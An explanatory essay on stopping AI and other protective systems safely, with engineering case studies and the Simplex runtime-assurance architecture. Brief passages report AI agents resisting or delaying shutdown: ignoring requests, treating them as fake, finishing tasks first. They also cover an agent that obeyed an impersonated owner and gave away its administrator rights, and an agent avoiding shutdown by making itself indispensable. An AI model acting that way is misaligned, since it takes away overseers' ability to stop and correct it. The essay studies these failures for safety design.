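# Must safety systems stay safe when interrupted? Shutdown-safe design and its limits for advanced AI

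## What does it mean to be safe when interrupted?

Some automated systems are meant to keep people safe, such as a car's emergency brake, an alarm on a chemical reactor, or software that screens a hospital's network for attacks. Engineers now build some of these systems with artificial intelligence, and they usually include a way to stop them, because any software can be wrong and an AI system can be wrong in ways its makers did not foresee. While the system is off, however, nobody gets its protection. Shutdown-safe design is the attempt to limit the harm this can cause, so that operators can stop a protective system without endangering the people who depend on it.

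AI researchers have mostly asked whether a system will let people switch it off. Safety engineers, who rarely deal with machines that resist being switched off, ask what condition the machine and its surroundings are in after it stops.

A hospital can illustrate both. Its network traffic passes through an AI filter, which blocks whatever looks like an attack and lets the rest through to the wards. The wards fetch patients' records over the same connection. Suppose the security staff suspect that the filter is faulty and want to intervene.

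### Four ways to interrupt a system

An interruption is any outside action that pauses, shuts down or overrides a running system. The staff could pause the filter, which freezes it with its memory intact so that it can carry on later. They could shut it down, which ends the program, and after a restart it may have lost track of an attack it was following. They could also override it, which means that a person or another system replaces its action while it keeps running, as when a technician releases a message that the filter has blocked. An override leaves most of the protection in place and makes the outcome depend on one human decision.

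Withdrawal of a service differs from all of these because the supplier, or a government acting through it, cuts off access. The hospital chooses neither the time nor the reason. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including customers whose own use had caused no trouble. Access returned in stages until 1 July.

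### Stopping, and what the stop leaves behind

Stop compliance means that a system obeys an authorised stop and does not try to prevent or manipulate it. A safe stop is one after which expected harm stays within a limit agreed beforehand. Compliance describes only the system's conduct, so judging whether a stop is safe also requires looking at its effects on the world, including on people who may never have heard of the system.

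Researchers can test compliance fairly directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) gave six kinds of shutdown request to seven AI models working as agents on tasks and recorded how often they failed to comply. Some models treated the request as possibly fake, and others kept working to finish the task. In one case, the model Kimi confirmed a request for a scheduled shutdown but delayed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. The delay counts as a failure to comply even if it harmed nobody.

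Philosophers' definitions have the same focus. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that an agent shut down on request in specified circumstances and that it not try to prevent such requests. The hospital's filter could meet both conditions and still stop unsafely. It could halt within a second of the command and leave the network open to an attacker who was waiting for the filter to stop.

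Conversely, a stop can be safe even when the system does not comply. Suppose an AI agent that drafts routine discharge letters ignores an order to stop. Perez points out that a model's output has effects only through the ordinary software that runs it, so a technician can still halt the agent by revoking its credentials or closing its account. The letters wait until morning, and no patient is harmed. The agent's disobedience would matter much more if the hospital later gave it access to prescriptions.

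The definition includes the word "authorised" because a system that stops for anybody has a security hole. Perez describes a case in which a stranger took on the display name of an agent's owner and told the agent to stop. Without any further check, the agent erased its own files, gave him its administrator rights and switched off. If a hospital's filter stopped for anybody, an attacker could switch it off with a polite message instead of having to defeat it.

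The two properties are logically separate, but in practice the lack of one can weaken the other. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish an obedient agent, which shuts down when asked, from a cautious one, which people can always shut down without making themselves worse off. They add the second requirement because an agent that obeys every command can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the hospital's staff know that switching off the filter will bring the wards to a halt, they will hesitate to do it even when they have good reason, so a perfectly obedient filter keeps running because nobody dares to order it to stop.

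### What engineers call the aftermath

Engineers call the condition that a stop should lead to a safe state, meaning one in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. The CCAM taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025) entry, part of an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, reproduces a narrower definition from ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles: an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". The EU's AI Act borrows the term for the condition in which a stop button should leave a high-risk system.

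The vehicle standard refers to failure, but an operator may stop a system that is working well, so a protective routine that starts only when it detects a fault may never start. A safe state must also be one in which the system can *remain*. The hospital might tolerate an unfiltered network for ten minutes but not for a week, so whether it is safe with the filter off depends on how long the filter stays off.

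A fail-safe system is designed to enter a safe state after a failure or loss of power. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. An aircraft's flight controls are the usual example. However, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving widely used both terms without defining them, and that some existing definitions were ambiguous.

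Fail-operational design can make a system harder for people to stop. Suppose the hospital runs a small watchdog program that restarts the filter whenever it goes down. This protects against crashes, but unless the watchdog can tell a crash from an authorised shutdown, staff will find the suspect filter running again a minute after they switched it off.

The fallback is whatever takes over after a stop: a person, a simpler controller, a weaker AI model or a manual procedure. A system that does its job well may not be able to stop safely. The CCAM taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) entry makes this distinction for cars. It treats driving and getting the car to a condition of minimal risk when driving can no longer continue as separate functions, and being able to perform one does not imply being able to perform the other. By the same reasoning, a filter's success rate against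 attacks is no evidence about what happens to the hospital's traffic in the minute after the filter stops.

### Three designs for the hospital filter

The simplest design lets traffic flow unfiltered when the AI filter stops. Hospital wards keep access to their records, laboratory results and scans, and the staff on duty may notice nothing, but cyberattacks can now get through too. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on hospital computer failures, reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on emergency "downtime procedures" after a successful cyberattack, and that the average cost is US$10 million.

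The opposite design blocks all traffic until the filter returns, which stops attacks through that connection but also stops the records. An accident in 2024 gives some idea of how this affects hospitals. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to software meant to protect computers from attack, and the computers crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of the internet-facing services of 2,232 US hospitals, which detected disruption at 759 of them, about a third. Of 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing health records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most services came back within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours.

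Those figures show how many services went down and for how long, but not how many patients were harmed, because Tully and colleagues measured from outside which services stopped responding and could not see how the wards coped. A crash of the hospital's own machines is also a broader failure than a blocked connection. Still, the outage is fair evidence that choosing to "block everything" is a medical decision as well as a security one.

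Security specialists call these two choices *fail safe* and *fail secure*, but the names can be misleading. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *fail safe* as a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified data, property and life but might still allow a security compromise. It describes *fail secure* as a way of ending them that preserves the secure state but might still damage some resource or entity. Opening the hospital's network is fail safe for the wards, and blocking it is fail secure. But the open design can still harm a patient whose operation is cancelled three days later because an intruder has locked the operating schedule.

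In the third design, an older filter takes over, using fixed rules to recognise known attacks. The wards keep access to their records and the network keeps some defence. The hospital loses protection against new kinds of attack, which is presumably why it bought the AI filter. Somebody also has to keep the old rules up to date, test the switchover and remember how to operate the older filter. If the two filters share a server or a source of updates, one fault can disable both. An attacker who knows that the fallback is weaker also has a motive to make the AI filter stop. This is still the most attractive of the three designs for most hospitals, provided that they pay for the upkeep.

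### Acceptable compared with what?

Whether any of these designs gives a safe stop depends on the limit on harm, which the hospital could reasonably set in at least three ways. It could require that an interruption leave patients no worse off than before the AI filter existed, or no worse off than if the hospital had relied on the fallback alone all along. Or it could set a fixed maximum level of harm, regardless of what the hospital used before.

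To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a successful attack disrupts the hospital for 24 days and delays care by 500 patient-hours each day, for a total of 12,000 patient-hours. The expected delay per day is then the daily chance of a successful attack multiplied by 12,000 patient-hours.

- With the AI filter running, the chance is 1 in 2,000, so the expected delay is 6 hours a day.
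- With no filter, the chance is 1 in 200, which gives 60 hours.
- With the older filter as the hospital's permanent defence, the chance is 1 in 500, which gives 24 hours. When it takes over suddenly, confusion during the switch adds 6 hours a day, for a total of 30.
- With all traffic blocked, attacks through the connection cease, but missing records delay care by 90 hours every day.
- In the years before the AI filter, staff updated the older filter's rules only once a month. The chance was 1 in 300, which gives 40 hours.

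Suppose finally that the fixed limit is 70 hours a day.

| When the AI filter stops | Expected delay per day | No worse than before the AI filter (40) | No worse than the fallback alone (24) | Fixed limit (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows unfiltered | 60 hours | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Traffic is blocked | 90 hours | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The older filter takes over | 30 hours | Passes | Fails | Passes |

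The same hospital with the same equipment has one acceptable design, none, or two, depending on the column. The middle column is the harshest here because the switch adds 6 hours, and this column counts against the hospital any harm that comes from having grown used to the AI filter. The first column is generous because past years were bad, and it might have been the harshest of the three if attackers had been rarer then. A fixed limit avoids both problems, but somebody has to justify the number, and all three designs would fail under a limit of 20 hours a day.

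The limit must also specify the period it covers. If the hospital allows 70 hours of expected delay for a whole interruption rather than for each day of it, the blocked network reaches the limit in about 19 hours, the unfiltered one in 28 and the older filter in 56. Every design is then acceptable if the interruption is short enough, including the one that failed in every column of the table.

Averages also leave out how much the losses vary. The unfiltered network loses nothing on most days but very occasionally loses 12,000 hours, while the blocked network always loses 90. A hospital could sensibly prefer the steady loss even though its average is higher. Carey and Everitt assume that any dislike of risk is already part of how the person values outcomes. Their formal test is whether expected value is at least zero, and zero can stand for whatever level one requires. The test therefore works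 with any of the three baselines but doesn't help in choosing among them.

None of the three compares the stop with the AI filter at its best, 6 hours a day. Under that comparison, every stop of a system that outperforms its fallback would fail. Falling back to the older filter, at 30 hours, would fail, and so would falling back to a much better one, at 7. Improving the protective system would therefore make it harder to justify ever switching it off.

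### A current definition of interruptibility

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point". It adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of interrupting it.

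Pausing, redirecting, stopping and the ban on tampering all concern compliance, while reversing concerns the aftermath. In the companion report, whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, undoing its effects. "Safely" also extends to the aftermath, but the definition gives no baseline for it, so two operators' readings of the word could differ as much as two columns of the table.

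Reversal also covers only part of the harm that a stop can leave behind, because it repairs only what an agent has done. If the hospital's filter has wrongly quarantined a doctor's messages, the staff can release them. But if they switch the filter off and an attack gets in an hour later, the damage happens because the filter was no longer working, so there is no action to reverse, and only a fallback already running during that hour could have helped.

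## When is stopping a machine dangerous?

Engineers were working out how to stop dangerous machines long before anyone built an AI system that needed stopping. Losing power makes some machines harmless within a second but causes others to hurt people.

### Machines that are safe at rest

An escalator is one of the easiest machines to stop, because once halted it serves as a staircase and needs no power or supervision. But a sudden stop can throw riders forward. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority in the 1980s used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency buttons stopped the escalator at once, and the authority did not publicise them because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs for the buttons only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator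 and strangled the rider.

Hesitating to stop a machine is usually more dangerous than stopping it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught him, tightening his shirt around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference. It still makes sense to let everybody press the button, even though a needless stop risks a fall, because failing to stop the escalator can kill someone.

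Some factory machines are safer if they are brought to rest before the power is cut. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. After a category 0 stop, a heavy saw blade keeps spinning until friction slows it, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor as a brake before cutting the power. Category 2 suits a robot arm that has to hold a load in the air between movements. The arm is still live, however, and the standard does not accept category 2 for emergency stops.

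A parked freight train caused a fatal accident because it needed power to stay in place. Perez recounts that on the evening of 5 July 2013, the driver left a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes fed by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down a burning engine is normally right, but this one was also helping to hold the train. Enough hand brakes would have held it without power.

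### Stopping a chemical plant in the right order

Operators cannot simply cut the power to a chemical plant, because the running equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. In a vessel where two chemicals react and give off heat, for example, some pumps feed in the chemicals and others circulate cooling water. If all the pumps stop together, the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting without cooling. The heat speeds up the reaction, which gives off more heat, until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts. A safe shutdown stops the feed first, keeps the cooling running until the reaction has died down, and then stops the rest.

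Plants protect this sequence with several layers. An operator responds to an alarm, an automatic shutdown acts if that response fails, and relief valves and physical containment back up both. The automatic layer, called the safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. Together they bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit.

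Most of these systems are de-energise-to-trip, which means that a loss of electricity causes the shutdown. For example, a valve on a fuel line needs a constant current to stay open, and a spring closes it when the current stops. A deliberate command, a cut cable and a dead power supply therefore all close the valve. Perez notes that this is the industry's dominant practice, though the standard for safety instrumented systems does not require it.

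A system designed to shut down when it loses power can stop a healthy plant because of a loose wire. Designers also have to choose the right resting position for each valve. A fuel valve should usually close when it loses power, but a cooling water valve should usually open. If neither position is safe, a spring that returns the valve to its resting position is not enough, and the plant needs equipment that keeps working when the power fails.

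A person or system also has to recognise the danger. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. The release killed four workers.

Attackers can also tamper with the shutdown system. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Attackers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, the investigators discovered it only because it accidentally sent the controllers into a failed safe state, which shut the plant down. De-energise-to-trip guards against broken parts, but a working controller with malicious instructions may never trip. If Triton had worked as intended, the plant could have kept running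 normally without its automatic protection, and its staff might have learned of this only in an emergency.

### Heat that outlasts the shutdown

Operators can stop the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. The fuel still releases heat afterward because the material left by earlier fissions continues to decay radioactively, and operators cannot stop this decay.

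*Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011), a briefing from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, estimated the decay heat in the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant after they shut down on 11 March 2011. The last column gives the estimate for each of Units 2 and 3, which were the same size.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full thermal power | Heat in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
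| At shutdown | 6.60% | 156.8 |
| 1 minute | 3.21% | 76.2 |
| 44 minutes | 1.37% | 32.5 |
| About 5 hours | 0.92% | 21.9 |
| About 17 hours | 0.73% | 17.3 |
| 9 days | 0.44% | 10.5 |
| 1 year | 0.21% | 5.0 |

A US Department of Energy handbook, reproduced in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, gives similar values for a typical reactor: about 7% at shutdown, 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. The exact share depends on how long the reactor has been running and at what power.

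Even one or two per cent of a reactor's power is a lot of heat. At atmospheric pressure, 32.5 megawatts can boil away about 14 kilograms of water every second, and the 5 megawatts left after a year can still boil away about two. Without cooling, the fuel heats up. According to KIT, its metal cladding oxidises rapidly above roughly 1,200 °C and melts at about 1,850 °C, and the fuel itself melts at 2,400 to 2,860 °C.

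The shutdown at Fukushima worked. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck, and TEPCO's *Accident Review*, the operator's account, reports that all the control rods went in automatically. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the main international investigation, found that the nuclear reaction was successfully controlled in all six units. The earthquake cut the power lines to the site, but emergency diesel generators started automatically and the cooling continued.

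Then the tsunami flooded the generators and the seawater pumps, and the batteries either flooded or ran down. The operators lost cooling and most of their instruments. Water levels in the three reactors fell until the fuel was exposed, and the hot cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which later exploded. All three cores melted. One of the explosions wrecked the building of Unit 4, which had been in planned shutdown before the earthquake. TEPCO believes that hydrogen reached it from Unit 3 through connected pipes.

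The IAEA attributes the loss of cooling partly to delays in lowering reactor pressure, which held up attempts to inject water by other means. It also found that the flood had disabled three levels of protection at once: the equipment for normal operation, the equipment for returning the plant to a safe state, and the safety systems for managing accidents.

The reactors had stopped as commanded, but they were not yet safe. Decay heat did not make a meltdown inevitable, however, since every reactor that had been running at the four other nuclear plants along the coast shut down safely. According to KIT, cooling during the generators' first hour of operation also removed much of the early heat. After 44 minutes, the heat had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level, but it could still melt the fuel. The Japanese authorities did not announce a "cold shutdown state" until 16 December, nine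 months later, and they had to write a special definition of the term for this plant.

### An aircraft that needs its computers

Reactor operators have at least some time to restore cooling, but the pilot of the X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, would have had almost no time to respond if its flight computers had stopped.

Most aircraft are stable, so if a gust lifts the nose, the tail tends to push it back down. The X-29's designers deliberately made it unstable in pitch, so a small movement of the nose up or down would grow unless the computers corrected it.

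The growth is roughly exponential. If a deviation starts at θ₀ degrees and doubles every T seconds, then after t seconds it is

θ(t) = θ₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose T, the time a deviation takes to double, is 0.15 seconds. A deviation of a tenth of a degree reaches one degree after half a second and about ten degrees after one second. If a pilot needs half a second to notice and react, the deviation is already ten times as large when he starts to correct it, and it keeps growing while he does. The X-29's computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. At that rate, the deviation in this example grows by only about 12% between adjustments.

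The pilot could not switch this function off and fly by hand, as the pilot of an ordinary aircraft can when its collision-avoidance system fails, so the designers relied on redundancy. The X-29 carried three digital flight computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if a second failed, control passed to the analogue computers. These were simpler, but they could keep the aircraft under control if they took over before it had strayed too far. Engineers can calculate that limit.

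The backups had to be of a different kind because the three digital computers ran the same program, so one programming error could make them all fail, much as one flood disabled the generators and pumps at Fukushima. If engineers on the ground had suspected a fault in the main program, they could have advised the pilot to switch to the analogue computers and land, but never to turn off both systems. Redundancy made an accidental stop very unlikely and allowed people to replace one controller with another, but they could not safely turn everything off until the aircraft had landed.

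### Where should a driverless car stop?

A car should be easier to stop safely than an aircraft, because it can stop within seconds and stand still without power, but it still needs a safe place to stop. Railways faced the same problem earlier. On current British trains, Perez explains, pulling a passenger alarm between stations does not apply the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Passengers who do not know this may try to escape on their own. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

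For self-driving cars, engineers call the goal a minimal risk condition. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition. A user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to it to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or leave the traffic first, depending on the design and the situation. "Minimal" means only the least risk available. The definition also concerns crashes, and a stationary car can do harm without crashing into anything.

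#### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Luu, in notes on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how the car stopped and then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise, the car's software had classified the frontal collision as a side impact. She survived with injuries.

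General Motors commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the system failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. Together, these errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

Clearing the lane is sensible after a scrape along the side, because a car standing in traffic could cause another collision. But this car had already stopped with a person underneath, and it should have stayed there. Moving again was supposed to reduce the risk, but it added to her injuries. A rule always to stay put would have protected her, though on a motorway the same rule could cause a pile-up. A car can therefore choose a safe stop only if it perceives its surroundings correctly, which is least likely just after a collision.

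#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop and take turns. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before going on. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time the requests came in fast enough to create a backlog, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

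A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Ten remote workers who need half a minute for each request can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. If demand doubles to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After a quarter of an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one blocks the road for seven and a half minutes before a worker gets to it.

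*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook stoppages for cars in the same data. Waymo had just over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so many of them must have stalled more than once. People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

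Some of the stalled cars obstructed emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the mayor's 5:46 p.m. text message telling Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was keeping a fire engine from a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m. It later told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City records may indicate a larger problem. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, mentions 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo and an ambulance that a robotaxi held up for 40 minutes. Those details are second-hand and deserve some caution.

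A single car can reasonably stop and wait for advice when its software can't handle a situation, but this works badly when hundreds of cars stop at once for the same reason and depend on the same few people for help. The cars also got in one another's way. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

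Waymo responded to a dangerous stop partly by making its cars stop less. Its main technical remedy was to send them more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If it works, the cars will depend less on human approval, though that may well be right for dark traffic lights.

The problem has since recurred in other forms. In July 2026, holiday gridlock held Waymo cars for so long that their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with a dead battery can't move aside when help comes and has to be towed. Waymo followed the storm in advance of the Bay Area floods of 18 November 2026, and reduced its fleet before pausing the service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). One car still blocked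 a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. Withdrawing cars before the trouble starts is probably the better approach, because a car in its depot cannot strand anyone, but it requires advance warning, which a substation fire does not give.

### What decides whether a safe state exists

Stored energy explains most of the difficulty in the older cases. A stopped escalator has hardly any left to release. But the oil train was uphill of the town, the chemical vessel still held unreacted contents, and the reactor's fuel was still decaying, so something had to keep holding or cooling them after the stop. Engineers can sometimes reduce this problem by designing the system to store less. A plant that keeps a few barrels of a dangerous chemical is easier to shut down safely than one that keeps a full tank.

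A fallback can help only if it takes over before the harm begins and lasts until the danger has passed. The X-29's analogue computers had to take over within a fraction of a second but needed to last only until landing. Fukushima's generators started soon enough but ran for only about an hour, and the fuel needed cooling for more than a year.

Other people's reliance on a machine can make stopping it dangerous even if the machine stores no energy. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine is dangerous, though it may be in the same mechanical condition as one parked in its depot. Reliance can also grow while the machine stays the same, as when a company adds cars to its fleet or a hospital loses the last employee who remembers the manual procedure. The hospital's AI filter doesn't need cooling and can't roll away, so reliance is almost the only reason it is harder to stop safely than an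 escalator.

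## How can a machine be kept stoppable at every moment, and at what cost?

The X-29's analogue computers could save the aircraft only if they took over before it had strayed too far. Runtime assurance enforces this kind of limit automatically. While a machine runs, a small program checks what the main controller is about to do and, if necessary, hands control to a fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

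A system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). He lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter, which then dived from above 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

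Auto GCAS overrode a person, but engineers can use the same arrangement to stop an AI controller. The signal to switch can come from the program that checks the controller or from a person pressing a button.

### How a Simplex system works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has four parts. The *advanced controller*, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The *fallback* is a simpler controller that engineers have shown meets its safety requirements. A *monitor* predicts where the advanced controller's next command would lead, and a *switch* passes on either that command or the fallback's.

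The advanced controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts what state the machine would be in afterwards. If the fallback could still take over from that state, the switch lets the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the switch discards the command and the fallback acts instead. On a fast machine, this cycle repeats many times a second.

Engineers have to verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch, but not the advanced controller. They can retrain or replace an AI controller without repeating that work, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI reaches its decisions. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

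After a switch to the fallback, the system needs a rule for giving control back. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot. This would be a bad rule after a person has stopped an AI controller because they suspected a fault, since the suspect controller would regain control as soon as the machine looked safe. In that case the switch needs a latch that keeps the fallback in control until a person releases it.

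### The recoverable set

The monitor needs a way to identify the states the fallback can handle. A state is everything about the machine and its surroundings that matters for safety, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The recoverable set, R, contains all the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe or bring it to safety.

R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

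Now let x be the present state and u the command that the advanced controller proposes. Let F(x, u) be the set of all states that the command might lead to by the next decision, allowing for gusts, slippery roads and other disturbances. The monitor permits the command only if

F(x, u) ⊆ R,

which means that every state it may lead to lies in R. Otherwise the fallback acts.

If the machine starts in R, a short proof by induction shows that it never leaves:

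1. Suppose that the machine is in R at some step.
2. If the monitor permits the advanced controller's command, the next state lies in R, because that is the condition for permitting it.
3. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts. The next state lies in R again, because a fallback that can keep the machine safe from here can carry on doing so one step later.
4. The machine is therefore in R at the next step, and by the same argument at every step after that.

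No matter who stops the advanced controller, or at which step, the fallback can handle the resulting state. The proof holds whether the advanced controller is brilliant, faulty or malicious.

The proof covers only stopping the advanced controller, and guarantees nothing if someone also cuts power to the fallback. "Safe" also means only what the engineers wrote into R. If they wrote "no collisions", a car that stops in front of a fire engine and blocks it still counts as safe.

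### What the proof takes for granted

The proof depends on a correct world model, because F has to include everything that might happen. If the road is icier than the model allows for, the car can leave R even though the monitor approved every command.

The monitor must also work and have correct data. If a navigation sensor failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it check its own inputs and stay inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is sensible, but it leaves the pilot without this protection when the aircraft already has a fault.

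The switch has to act in time, and the fallback must not fail for the same reason as the advanced controller. If each fails in one hour out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of a million. But if a tenth of the advanced controller's failures come from something that also disables the fallback, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both fail together in about one hour out of 10,000, a hundred times as often.

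### How a weak fallback slows the machine down

A car approaching an obstacle shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose that the fallback can only brake in a straight line. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the obstacle is d metres away, the car is in R only if

v²/(2a) ≤ d, or v ≤ √(2ad).

A car with 100 metres left and brakes that slow it by 6 m/s every second (6 m/s²) can stop in time if its speed is no more than √1,200, or about 34.6 m/s.

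Suppose the car is travelling at a steady 34 m/s and the monitor decides ten times a second. Holding that speed for one more step would leave the car with 96.6 metres, where the limit is 34.05 m/s, so the monitor permits it. A second step would leave 93.2 metres, where the limit is 33.4 m/s, so the monitor rejects it and the fallback applies the brakes. The car then has 96.6 metres left and needs 96.3 to stop.

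Handing over also takes time. If the car keeps its speed for τ seconds before the brakes act, it covers a further vτ metres, and the condition becomes

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d, or v ≤ −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad).

| Fallback | Highest permitted speed at 100 m |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 m/s², no delay | 34.6 m/s (125 km/h) |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | 26.8 m/s (96 km/h) |
| The same, but the car speeds up by 2 m/s² during the delay | 24.2 m/s (87 km/h) |
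| Brakes at 2 m/s², no delay | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | 17.2 m/s (62 km/h) |

A delay of a second and a half reduces the maximum safe speed by almost 8 m/s, even with the same brakes. The third row is included because a faulty controller may make the situation worse during the handover, and the monitor has to allow for that too.

Neither formula includes the advanced controller's skill. An AI driver that could steer safely around the obstacle at 40 m/s must still slow to 34.6 m/s, because the fallback cannot steer. Its makers can raise this limit by improving the brakes or speeding up the handover, but not by improving the AI. The safety tax, meaning the performance they give up to be able to stop the car at any moment, therefore grows as the AI gets better.

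### Switching too early

Engineers usually add a buffer by switching somewhat before the edge of R, in case the model or the sensors are slightly wrong. A wide buffer protects against more errors but causes more needless interventions, which may lead people to turn the protection off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably be enough to get it turned off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They also gave pilots an off switch, which helped pilots trust the system.

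To decide how late Auto GCAS should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. This leaves little room for error, but pilots might switch off a system that acted earlier, and it would then give them no protection.

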